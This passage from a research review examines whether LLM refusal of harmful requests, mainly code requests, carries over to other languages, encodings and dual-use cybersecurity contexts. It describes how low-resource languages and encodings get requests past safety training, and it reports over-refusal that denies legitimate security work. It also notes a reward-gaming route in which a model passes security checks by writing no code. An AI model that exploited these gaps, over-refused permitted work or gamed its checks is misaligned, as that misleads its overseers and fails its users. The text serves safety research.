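The model matters as well as the language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied the same three models as Aziz and colleagues, in eight mostly better-resourced languages. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features. In Llama and Qwen, the features that predicted safe or harmful answers lay close to the features that marked a prompt's language, especially in the late layers. In Gemma, the two kinds were largely separate. Gemma also kept most of its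 refusal behavior in low-resource languages, which is consistent with a link between this separation and refusal across languages, but three models are too few to establish one.

### What it means for harm to be represented

High AUCs in low-resource languages are evidence against a strict version of the wording view, which holds that unfamiliar requests produce activations far from the model's representation of what to refuse. They also seem to conflict with Oppong and colleagues' finding that harmful requests in African languages usually retain less than 10% of the English signal.

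A low retained share and a high AUC can occur together because the share measures distance and the AUC measures order. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages are 10 units apart in English but only 1 unit apart in Twi along the same direction. If scores within each Twi group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a unit, the Twi AUC is still about 0.92.

This cannot explain the negative shares, which mean harmful requests scored lower on average than safe text. Oppong and colleagues found negative shares for Amharic in both Llama and Qwen, whereas Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above chance for Amharic in similar models. The two teams used different layers and safe text, and one derived its direction from English alone while the other combined ten languages. Any of these differences could explain why their results disagree.

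High AUCs might also come from differences in style rather than harm. Aziz and colleagues, Ivanova, and Wang and colleagues all translated requests from the same English sources, taking the harmful ones from collections of harmful instructions and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The two groups therefore differ in style as well as in harm, and translation can preserve style, since a command that is blunt in English is usually still blunt in Khmer.

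In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how serious this problem can be. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One probe for Llama 3.1 was trained on harmless requests from Alpaca and harmful ones from AdvBench, which also supplied some of those translated requests. It correctly classified 99.5% of requests similar to its training data.

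The researchers then replaced the harmful content in the AdvBench requests with harmless content, keeping the grammar and length the same. The probe's accuracy fell to 20.6% because it still labeled most of these harmless requests as harmful. When they also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had evidently learned the phrasing of AdvBench requests more than their content. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original requests.

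These probes use the last layer. Aziz and colleagues used a middle one, so their direction may depend less on phrasing. IndoSafety can't show whether it does, because the dataset has no harmless requests of its own and the team paired it with translations from Alpaca. If the harmfulness direction does partly reflect style, the evidence would fit a modified version of the wording view, in which refusal depends on resemblance to the training examples but translation preserves that resemblance.

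Matched pairs give better evidence. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) tested Sarvam-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model built for Indian languages, on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a closely matched harmless one. The requests were in English and five Indian languages. In a middle layer, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests in English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the corresponding directions in the Indian languages. The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, with the harmful and harmless averages 22 to 25 units apart, compared with 37 in English.

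Style is a less likely explanation here, since the twins are so similar. But Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, mostly in English letters even when the request is in an Indian language. It may in effect translate the request first, which other models might not do. The developer also trained it to handle all five languages, so the results may not extend to languages in which a model has had little training.

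### Information that a model carries but doesn't use

Even a direction that tracks harm perfectly may not affect the model's decision. Information is decodable if a classifier can extract it from the activations, but the model uses that information only if changing it changes what the model does. High AUCs show that harm is decodable, and adding the direction to the activations tests whether the model uses that information.

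Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model can encode a request as harmful without encoding refusal. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. A harmful request that the model answered could therefore group with harmful requests at the first position and with accepted requests at the second.

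The team then asked the models whether a given request could cause harm. Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though this could make the model refuse the request. The harmfulness direction seems to affect whether the model classifies a request as harmful, and the refusal direction seems to affect whether it refuses. *HARC* (2026) proposes a training method that links the two directions more closely.

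Kompella and Mahajan found a similar division in Sarvam-30B. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction and largest in the late layers. The model sends each token through a few of its many specialized components, called experts. In a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language, but at most two were in the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that a shared signal of harm passes through different components in different languages, so refusal could fail in one language and work in another.

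Their causal test supports this account. Adding the harmfulness direction at every step of an answer turned 65% of the compliant answers to harmful requests into refusals, but led the model to refuse only 4% of the harmless requests. Adding a random direction turned about 13% of the compliant answers to harmful requests into refusals.

These findings also make the results from 23 languages harder to interpret. Aziz and colleagues measured activations at the final token of the prompt. If that token comes after the closing markers, their "harmfulness score" may partly measure how inclined the model already is to refuse. A low score would then be another sign that the model was not inclined to refuse, rather than evidence that it had recognized harm and failed to act on it.

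A low score could also mean that the model understood only part of the request, such as one alarming word in a Sinhala sentence. Its activations would then shift slightly in the harmful direction, enough for a high AUC across many requests but perhaps not for a refusal. The problem would be weak recognition, even though the scores would look the same as those in the threshold example.

Small models often misunderstand requests in lower-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could summarize a request's harmful goal in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Larger and closed models identified 60.1% to 94.7% in those languages. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested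 are in the smaller size range.

Misunderstanding also affects how the refusal rates should be interpreted. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count a garbled or irrelevant answer as a failure to refuse, so an average refusal rate of 43.9% doesn't mean that the models helped with the other 56.1%. In the tool-use study just described, reviewers examined 200 answers that the small models gave in Chinese and Hindi and that a judge had rated as not harmful. Only 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5% sidestepped the request or failed as answers in that language. A model that can't write a coherent answer in a language may also be unable to write a coherent refusal.

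The case that models recognize harm but fail to act on it is therefore strongest for Sarvam-30B, because the model handles the languages tested and each request has a matched counterpart. The evidence shows that the smaller models from 2024 have at least some information about harm in most of the languages tested, but not whether they fail to refuse because they recognize harm weakly or because recognition is only weakly linked to refusal.

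These studies use requests about harms in general and don't report separate results for code, which could differ. Programmers often keep English technical terms when they write in other languages, which might make harmful code requests easier for a model to recognize. The harm in a code request may also depend on how someone plans to use an ordinary-looking program, and an average over openly harmful requests would not capture that. The studies also varied only the human language. Models represent code in different programming languages in partly similar ways, but the studies did not test whether a harmfulness direction found with requests for Python also applies to requests for Fortran.

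## The view that broader training and explicit reasoning close the gap

If models fail to refuse harmful code requests in unfamiliar languages or obfuscations because safety training covered too few of them, developers could train on more. They could also teach a model to work out what a request asks for before answering, so that its decision depends less on how the request is written.

Early attempts to add languages to safety training were discouraging. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) describes an experiment in which safety training in high-resource languages helped, while training in low-resource languages had a negligible effect. Another survey, *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), reports a suspicion that the problem began in pretraining and that safety examples couldn't correct it. Three studies from 2026 had much better results, including in languages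 absent from the training.

### Refusal training in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues built their 12-language training set, RefusEU, to test whether refusal training in English is enough. It has 2,889 preference pairs per language. Language models wrote the harmful requests directly in each language, covering 14 kinds of harm in ten styles. One kind is code misuse, but the main results combine all 14.

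The team took versions of Llama 3.1 that had lost their refusal behavior, so that new refusals would come mainly from the new training, and trained them on different mixes of languages. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests in the six languages the team classed as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training | Examples | Harmful answers, 8 billion parameters | Harmful answers, 70 billion parameters |
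|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original model | – | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| Refusal removed, no new training | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

The larger model behaved as this view predicts. After training in English only, it still gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the requests overall and 19.8% of those in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages nearly eliminated harmful answers. But the smaller model did better with English alone than with all 12 languages, so the paper's conclusion that English is not enough holds only for the larger model. After the English-only training, the smaller model also often replied in the wrong language, especially to requests in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It may have learned to default to an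 English refusal.

The broader mixes also contained more examples, so these results can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. In further runs, the team kept the quantity fixed and trained the smaller model on one language at a time. After training in English, it gave harmful answers to an average of 2.7% of requests in the other 11 languages, compared with 22% after training in Latvian. Training in Latvian still cut harmful answers to English requests from 75% to 35%. Refusal therefore carries over between languages, but much better after training in some languages than in others. It also carried over more easily between closely related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

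In these tests, only the language was new. The test requests came from the same process as the training requests and covered the same harms, and all 12 languages use the Latin alphabet. The test set also has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, but that kind of test doesn't measure over-refusal either.

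### Using a model as its own teacher

Training like this needs a good answer for every request in every language. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, avoided this requirement by training one copy of a model to match another. The "student" copy is given only the request in, say, Bengali. The "teacher" copy is also given the English version and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. Because the model already refuses well in English, the teacher usually refuses. Training then moves the student's predictions for each next token toward the teacher's.

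Some tokens matter more than others, since the first few words of an answer often settle whether it is a refusal. The method therefore gives each token *t* a weight:

*w*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *H*<sub>t</sub>) × (1 − *q*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *H*<sub>t</sub> is the teacher's uncertainty about the next token, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *q*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's most likely token. In an invented example, the teacher assigns nearly all its probability to a refusing word (*H* = 0.1), but the student assigns that word only 0.2. The weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For a later word where several choices would do (*H* = 0.6) and the student assigns 0.7 to the teacher's most likely one, the weight is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the first word counts six times as much.

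The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The team tested the models in these four languages and six others, using different and harder sets of requests. They counted an answer as a failure if it was unsafe or invalid. On one set, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) failed on an average of 28.9% of requests in the six new languages before training and 2.5% afterward. In Swahili, its failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Ordinary supervised training also worked well in most of the new languages, but left a failure rate of 50.8% in Swahili.

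These gains don't require a recent model, since Llama 2, from 2023, had an average failure rate of only 2.5% across all ten languages after self-distillation. The discouraging early results may therefore have come as much from the training method as from pretraining.

Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters) was an exception. It still failed on 63.8% of the Swahili requests after one version of the training, but only 6.7% of its answers were unsafe, while 57.1% were invalid. Qin and colleagues found that it reasoned safely in English and then couldn't write a proper answer in Swahili. The training seems to have taught it to reason in English rather than to refuse in Swahili.

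The English reasoning contributed a good deal to the results. Llama 3's average failure rate was 7.0% when the teacher had only the English request, 8.0% when it had only the instruction to reason, and 2.0% when it had both. When the teacher instead received a ready-made refusal to imitate, the rate was 11.6% and Llama's score on a knowledge test fell from 48.2 to 18.6.

The method requires good translations and a model that already refuses reliably in English. The main checks for side effects used knowledge and mathematics questions, which rarely sound dangerous, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

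### Training only the parts that languages share

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched models for components that support refusal in more than one language. They first identified neurons, the individual units in a layer, that contributed strongly to refusing harmful requests but not to answering harmless ones. They then linked neurons in neighboring layers if the two tended to be active together or if changing one altered the other, and called the result a safety pathway. The English pathway overlapped slightly with those of other languages. Removing this overlap made models refuse much less often, while removing the same number of random connections made little difference.

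The team then trained models on harmful requests paired with safe answers, in English and in translation, but changed only the weights in the English pathway, which make up less than 1% of each model. They left one language at a time out of training and tested Gemma 2 in that language. Across five such languages, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 3.7% to 0.7% on one test set and from 10.1% to 3.9% on another.

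Gemma was a fairly easy case because it already refused most of these requests. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the paper gives two different rates for the original Gemma in Bengali on the same test set (13.0% and 20.3%). Each run left out only one language, so the training could still include a related one, such as Nepali when the test language was Bengali.

It's also unclear how much the pathways contribute. On one test set, training a random set of connections the same size as the pathway reduced Llama 3.1's harmful answers from 31.9% to 9.0%, and training the pathway reduced them to 5.0%. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the translated examples. For Gemma, the random set barely helped, but a standard method that trains a small number of added weights did as well as the pathway.

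A separate program can also learn to recognize harmful requests in languages it wasn't trained on. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) trained a detector on nine languages at a time to flag prompts designed to get around safety training, then tested it on a tenth language. Its F1 score, which combines the share of such prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.88 to 1. The published rates suggest that each language had only about 30 of these prompts, so missing one or two would change the score noticeably.

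### Reasoning before answering

No training set can cover every form of a harmful request, because people can always invent another encoding or phrasing. A model that reasons before answering could restate an unfamiliar request in plain terms and then decide whether to refuse it.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a training method based on this idea for the company's o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI blamed earlier failures on two causes: models had to respond at once, and they had to infer the safety rules from labeled examples because nobody had taught them the rules directly. The method has four steps:

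1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives sample requests together with the written rules that apply to them. It writes its reasoning and an answer, and a second model that can see the rules filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI removes the rules from the requests and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
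4. In reinforcement learning, a model with access to the rules scores the answers.

OpenAI reported that o1 was less likely than GPT-4o both to give harmful answers and to over-refuse. It also reported "strong generalization" to safety situations unlike those in training. In the announcement's main example, o1 receives an encoded request. In its reasoning, it decodes the message, identifies what the user wants, compares this with the rules and refuses.

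This shows that the process can work, but not how often it does. The announcement gives no separate figures for encodings or for languages other than English, so it doesn't establish whether those forms were new to the model. A direct test would be to train one model without any encoded or non-English safety examples and compare it with one trained on the full set. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the method's effect either, because o1 was also better at reasoning in general.

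Even clear success at refusing encoded requests would be compatible with the wording view. Once a model decodes a request, its reasoning contains a plain English version that resembles the examples from safety training, and that familiar wording could trigger the refusal. The same may be true of the self-distilled models, which learned from a teacher that reasoned in English, and of Sarvam-30B, which reasons mostly in English letters. If so, reasoning makes unfamiliar requests familiar, and it should help least when the harm is still hard to see after the model restates the request.

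### Security rules for a coding model

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of this approach for code. It adapts deliberative alignment to a coding model based on Qwen 2.5. In the first stage, rule learning, the model writes an analysis of what the user wants and which security rules apply, followed by an answer. Automatic checks discard bad answers, and the model trains on the rest. The rules forbid malicious code and code with security flaws, but allow explanations of general security concepts.

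The second stage is reinforcement learning on a larger set of tasks, with rewards for safe answers, working code and helpful replies to harmless security questions. The team noticed that a model could pass every check for security flaws by writing no code, so they gave refusals only 80% of the full reward on secure-coding tasks.

The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter version. Refusals and harmless explanations both count as safe responses.

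| Test | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Safe responses to requests from human testers | 94.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Answers to harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks | 84.4% | 62.5% | 92.7% |
| Secure answers to harmless coding requests with security terms | 86.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% |
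| Answers to harmless general requests that sound unsafe | 95.2% | 93.2% | 98.0% |

Training could hardly improve safety on the harmful requests because the original model already responded safely to nearly all of them. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues gave every model a prompt that listed the rules and asked for a safety check first. The clearer benefit was less over-refusal, which came from the second stage. Learning the rules had at first made the model refuse many more of the harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks.

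A 14-billion-parameter version did not show this temporary increase in over-refusal. Its rate of safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks fell from 99.1% to 96.2% by the end of training, which the team attributes to randomness. The test had 1,000 requests, so this drop means about 29 more unsafe answers. That is too many for the choice of requests alone to explain, though another training run might have turned out differently.

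In tests with several kinds of disguised requests, the larger version gave safe responses to about 95% of them on average. But some of the disguises came from the same collections as the training data, so this is only partly a test of new kinds of disguise.

The security training focused on Python, where the share of secure code rose from 74.6% to 94.3%. It also rose in all seven other programming languages tested, by an average of 15 points, ranging from 6 in C# to 35 in Java. Reasoning about security therefore seems to carry over from one programming language to another. However, the test covered accidental flaws, and the team didn't report refusals of malicious requests by programming language.

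A model can also score high on secure code while refusing too many harmless requests. A model trained with SafeCoder, an earlier method, produced 97.9% secure code on one test set but answered only 26.3% of the harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks.

### Malware that was absent from training

In *MOCHA*, Wahed, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal extends to a new kind of malware. They created about 10,000 malicious coding requests and used them to train nine open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, leaving one of their 13 malware categories out of the training.

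The models' average refusal rate rose from 27.5% to 55.2% in a test that mixed the categories, and from 17.1% to 40.0% in the category they had not trained on. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to the new category, but the trained models still complied with more than half of the requests in it.

The test requests involved new kinds of harm, but the same process generated them and the training requests, using the same list of disguises, and all the requests were in English. The RefusEU tests did the opposite, using a new language with familiar kinds of harm. Neither study shows what happens when both the kind of harm and the way of asking are new.

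Four public test sets written by other researchers come closer. On the largest, the average refusal rate rose from 29.8% to 51.6% after the training. Wahed and colleagues report an average gain of 19.7 points across all four sets, but their results for the nine models give an average gain of about 15. They seem to have divided the total by seven instead of nine. On another set, most models refused every request even before the training.

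The trained models did about as well as before on ordinary programming problems, so they hadn't begun to refuse coding requests in general. But those problems don't involve security, and SafeCoder's results show why that matters. The main MOCHA results also include no harmless requests from people who defend systems.

### When better understanding opens new gaps

A model can't help with a harmful request it can't read, so mismatched generalization may get worse as models learn to understand more encodings and languages. *Against The Achilles' Heel* reports that many failures on requests in unusual forms occurred only in capable models such as GPT-4, and calls them a property that emerges with scale. If that pattern continues, new capabilities could create gaps faster than training closes them. In the *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI similarly expects reasoning to bring substantial benefits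 but also risks from "heightened intelligence".

The argument involves two quantities. Let *u* be the share of harmful requests in some form that a model understands well enough to answer usefully, and let *r* be the share of those that it refuses. The share that receives harmful help is then:

*h* = *u* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model understands 10% of the requests in an encoding and refuses none of them, so *h* is 10%. A stronger model understands 80% and refuses half of those, which raises *h* to 40%. A third model understands 98% and refuses 95% of those, so *h* falls to about 5%. Greater capability first makes the problem worse and then, together with better refusal, makes it smaller than it was at the start.

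Those who expect broader training and explicit reasoning to close the gap can therefore accept that new capabilities open new gaps. Their view requires only that refusal catches up, which they expect because a model that understands a request better also has more to base a refusal on. Critics expect refusal to lag whenever a model gains an ability that its safety training didn't anticipate.

Researchers would need models that differ in capability but have had the same safety training to decide between these views. They could estimate *u* with harmless tasks in the unusual form, and *r* from the harmful requests the models understand. If *r* rises along with *u* in forms that the training left out, refusal is catching up, but if only *u* rises, the critics are right.

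RefusEU comes nearest to this design because it trained both sizes of Llama on the same examples. After English-only training, the larger model gave more harmful answers than the smaller one in the six low-resource languages (9.1% against 3.3%). After training in all 12 languages, it gave fewer than the smaller one (0.8% against 6.0%). In this case, whether greater capability opened a gap or helped to close it seems to have depended on how broad the training was.

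This is only one pair of models, though, and Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure how many of the requests each model understood. Other developers had removed the refusal behavior from the two starting models, apparently by different methods, and that difference may also have affected the results.

The MOCHA results better support the idea that refusal catches up. After the same training, the smallest Qwen 2.5 coding model refused 23.5% of requests in the new malware category, and the largest refused 71.0%. But those requests were in English, which all the models could read to some degree, so the test provides little evidence about forms that only a stronger model understands.

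A version of Qwen 3 that wrote better Swahili could replace the current model's invalid Swahili answers with refusals or with harmful help. Qwen 3 reasons safely in English, which makes refusals more likely, as long as the new version keeps reasoning in English once it can reason in Swahili.

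## The view that what code does cannot settle whether to refuse it

Broader training and explicit reasoning may help a model work out what a request asks for, but some researchers think this would not be enough for dual-use code. Even a model that could tell exactly what any program does, which no method can guarantee, might be right to refuse only one of two requests for the same program.

A backup tool finds files on one computer and copies them to another, often unattended. A data-theft tool does the same against the owner's wishes. Rclone has been used for both. MITRE's *Rclone* (2022), an entry in a public catalog of attackers' tools and techniques, describes it as a program for syncing files with services such as Dropbox and Google Drive, and adds that criminals have used it in several ransomware campaigns. A model that judged such programs only by what they do would either refuse many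 people who need backups or sometimes help a thief.

### Behavior, intent and authorization

A refusal could depend on what the code does, what the user intends, or whether the user has permission. A hired security tester breaks into a company's systems with its permission and for its benefit. A stranger who does the same to warn the company has good intentions but no permission. An employee who copies customer records to sell them has bad intentions, though the employee may have permission to open the files.

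Under criminal law, the same program can be used legally or illegally. According to the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's 2001 Cybercrime Convention, a person commits an offense such as illegal access only by acting intentionally and "without right". Testing a system with its owner's permission is therefore legal, even if the tester runs the same programs as a criminal. A court can read contracts and question witnesses to find out whether the tester had permission, but a model usually has only the text of the request.

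The table shows what a faithful translation or rewrite preserves.

| | In the copying example | What the request can show | After translation or rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The program copies files to another machine | Most of it, if the request is specific | Stays the same |
| Intent | The user wants to protect the files, or to steal them | Only the purpose the user states | The stated purpose stays, and the real one is no easier to see |
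| Authorization | The owner has agreed, or has not | Only a claim of permission | The claim stays, still without proof |

A looser rewrite of a request can omit the stated purpose or the claim of permission while still describing the same program. The model then has less information about why the code is wanted or whether its use is authorized, so a different decision isn't necessarily a failure to generalize.

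### What a claim of permission is worth

In the cyber defense competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models were nearly twice as likely to refuse a request if it mentioned authorization. Among requests that contained attack vocabulary, they refused 50.0% of those that claimed authorization and 28.7% of those that didn't, although the published rates imply that the 50.0% comes from only about ten requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts at deception. Because anyone can claim to have permission, a model could reasonably ignore the claim. Refusing more often because of it would make sense only if people with bad intentions made such claims more often than others did, and everyone in the competition was authorized.

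David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, also tested a statement of permission. They gave agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) 30 authorized security tasks in an isolated environment. The official version of Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) succeeded in 1 of 150 runs without the statement and in none of 150 with it. The model never refused with or without the statement, so these runs cannot show whether the statement reduces refusals.

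The main comparison in that study can't show what safety training does either. It paired four official models with copies that other people had altered to refuse less. The altered copy of this Gemma model succeeded in 14.0% of the security runs, against 0.7% for the official one. That is weak evidence that safety training hinders defenders, because the altered copy was even further ahead in one set of ordinary coding tasks (40.0% against zero), and the altered copies of Qwen and Llama did slightly worse than the official models on security. David and Gervais had set four conditions for attributing a difference to safety training, and they report that their results don't meet them.

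In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can't reliably verify authorization and should examine the target before deciding whether to help. Under their proposal, agents would always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, electric power and transport, always help with obvious practice targets, and decide all other cases by context. They tested eight models on tasks set in websites from the four protected sectors. Agents examined the site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. GPT-5.2 refused in 62% of its runs, but usually without examining the site first.

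Examining a website can show that it belongs to a hospital, but not whether the hospital hired the person making the request. A rule to always refuse in healthcare would therefore also block a hospital's own security testers. Jones and colleagues describe their categories as a starting point and leave most security work in the context-dependent group.

### Irregular's five criteria

Another approach is to make refusal decisions that don't depend on knowing the user's intent or authorization. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The framework was developed at Irregular, an AI security company, with partial funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

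Linder and colleagues began from inconsistencies in existing models. Three leading models received two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that seemed to hold passwords, copy them, and delete the record of recent activity. Only one request opened with a malicious purpose, and all three models refused that one and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues consider stated intent an unreliable basis for refusal, since people with bad intentions can choose not to mention them.

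They also object to banning whole topics. An attacker may begin by scanning code for weaknesses, but a company scans its own code to find what needs repair, and a ban would stop both. Existing lists of attack techniques are also too coarse for deciding what to refuse. These lists put two requests about making a program start automatically in the same category, although one concerned Windows, where ordinary software routinely does this, and the other a company's network equipment, where it is less common and harder to detect.

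Experts at Irregular wrote sample requests and looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions. They revised the criteria until they found no more obvious pairs like this. The final version has five criteria.

| Criterion | What experts judge | Lowest to highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | Almost none to nearly all |
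| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant to attack | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would contain | Non-expert to more than ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users make such a request | Almost never to routinely |

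Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary for general readers, describes the main change as comparing a request's offensive and defensive value instead of asking only whether it is offensive. For the cloud storage request, the experts judged that complying would carry out core steps of a theft. They rated the risk as moderate, the complexity as low to moderate, the defensive benefit as limited and the frequency of legitimate use as low. These ratings are the same with or without the malicious opening.

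A developer has to choose rules for combining the ratings into a decision. The strictest of the three sample policies allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, so it would refuse both versions of the cloud storage request. A plain nightly backup would presumably pass, since it protects against lost data and adds little to an attack. If the user also wanted the program to hide from the computer's owner and erase its traces, the request would rate higher for its contribution to a theft and lower for how often people make it for legitimate reasons, so some of what looks like intent is visible in the requested behavior.

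But developers who agree on the ratings can still disagree about what to refuse. Linder and colleagues list nine sample combinations of ratings. The most permissive policy allows eight, the middle one allows five, and the strictest allows only one, although by its written description it should allow two. The strictest policy also refuses a request to review a company's domain settings and suggest security improvements, although the experts thought this would contribute almost nothing to an attack.

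Ignoring stated intent can also mean allowing requests that most people would want refused. If someone asks for a backup script and adds that they plan to steal their employer's files, the code is the same as in any other backup request, so the ratings would allow it. An admission of bad intent is also better evidence than a claim of good intent, since users have little reason to falsely admit bad intent.

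The frequency criterion could also make refusal depend on surface form again. Legitimate users rarely encode their requests, and they make fewer requests in Yoruba than in English. If developers counted requests with similar wording, the same request would seem more suspicious in a rare language or encoding. To avoid this, they would have to count requests with similar meaning, but Linder and colleagues leave the definition of "very similar" requests to future work.

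For now, the framework depends on human experts to apply its criteria, and they sometimes disagree, for instance about whether a task requires one to three years of experience or more than three. Linder and colleagues haven't shown that a model or classifier can apply the criteria. They also rate each request separately, which can miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking requests. They suggest monitoring across requests and giving wider access to users whose identity a developer has verified.

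### Judging the answer instead of the user

A model can also give part of the help that a user wants. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. The team attributed this to training that made refusal depend on the apparent intent of the user. They replaced it with a reward that depends on the answer:

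*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a complete but clearly unsafe answer has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so it scores 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a safe general explanation 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model learns to help as far as the rules allow. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

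In an experiment that changed only the kind of safety training, the new method made answers to dual-use requests safer, while safety stayed about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. The test used about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users on many subjects, so it doesn't establish how well the method works for code, which can't always stay general the way an explanation can. For example, a backup program has to copy files to be useful.

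Even general explanations may reveal too much. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests covering seven kinds of harm, including attacks on computer systems. Each set had harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, which differed in purpose. For the dual-use versions, an automatic judge rated 58% of general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers in which the model first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that in detail. For example, someone who wants to copy files from a computer might get a program that asks the owner for approval before each copy.

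These rates are uncertain because the judge agreed least with human raters on the dual-use answers. On a scale from 0 to 3, its harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 points for the dual-use answers, compared with about 0.2 for the harmless and malicious versions.

### The same request in different conversations

Models also respond to context that reveals little about behavior, intent or authorization. For *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 3R-Bench from 150 real questions on an English-language security forum. Three experts classed 50 as benign, 50 as ambiguous and 50 as high-risk. The team sent the questions to eight models, alone and after prepared conversations, and recorded whether the model refused, gave limited help or gave full help, or whether the provider blocked the request before the model answered.

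In one experiment, the team kept the wording of the 50 ambiguous requests the same and changed only the conversation before them. The models gave full help in 75.3% of cases when the request came alone, 57.8% when the assistant appeared to have refused earlier in the conversation, and 81.0% when it appeared to have helped. An earlier refusal adds no information about the user's permission or purpose, so this difference is hard to defend.

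Most of the drop in full help from 75.3% to 57.8% would not have shown up in a refusal rate, because outright refusals rose only from 9 to 35 out of 400, while limited answers rose from 76 to 128. A smaller repeat with 20 requests confirmed that full help was less common after a refusal than after help, but did not confirm that earlier help makes a model more willing than it is when the request comes alone.

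A second experiment used 75 requests, 25 from each class, and two versions of a longer conversation about the task. The table shows how often the models gave full help.

| Setting | Benign | Ambiguous | High-risk | Benign minus high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 99.5% | 72.0% | 51.0% | 48.5 |
| Longer conversation, first version | 90.0% | 49.5% | 32.0% | 58.0 |
| Longer conversation, second version | 93.0% | 53.0% | 35.0% | 58.0 |

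Across all three classes, the rate of full help fell from 74.2% to 57.2% in the first version and 60.3% in the second. After a longer conversation, the models distinguished benign from high-risk requests somewhat better, but they also withheld help from more people with harmless requests. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added context might help some models see the user's goal, but that can't fully explain the results, because full help also fell for benign requests. The models also differed widely. In the first version, six of the eight gave full help less often than when the request came alone, and the other two gave it more often.

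The benchmark has no requests in other languages or encodings, so it tests the effect of context, not surface form. The prepared conversations may also differ from real ones. One of the tested models, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers. The experts confirmed all 200 of the grades they reviewed, but only after discussing them together, which could have made the experts agree more often.

The experts' labels show how much permission matters. When screening the questions, the team treated phrases such as "my server" as claims of permission, not proof. In the paper's main example, the user describes testing their own website, but the experts classed the request as high-risk and judged that it should be refused. If the user was telling the truth, that decision denied help to the site's owner.

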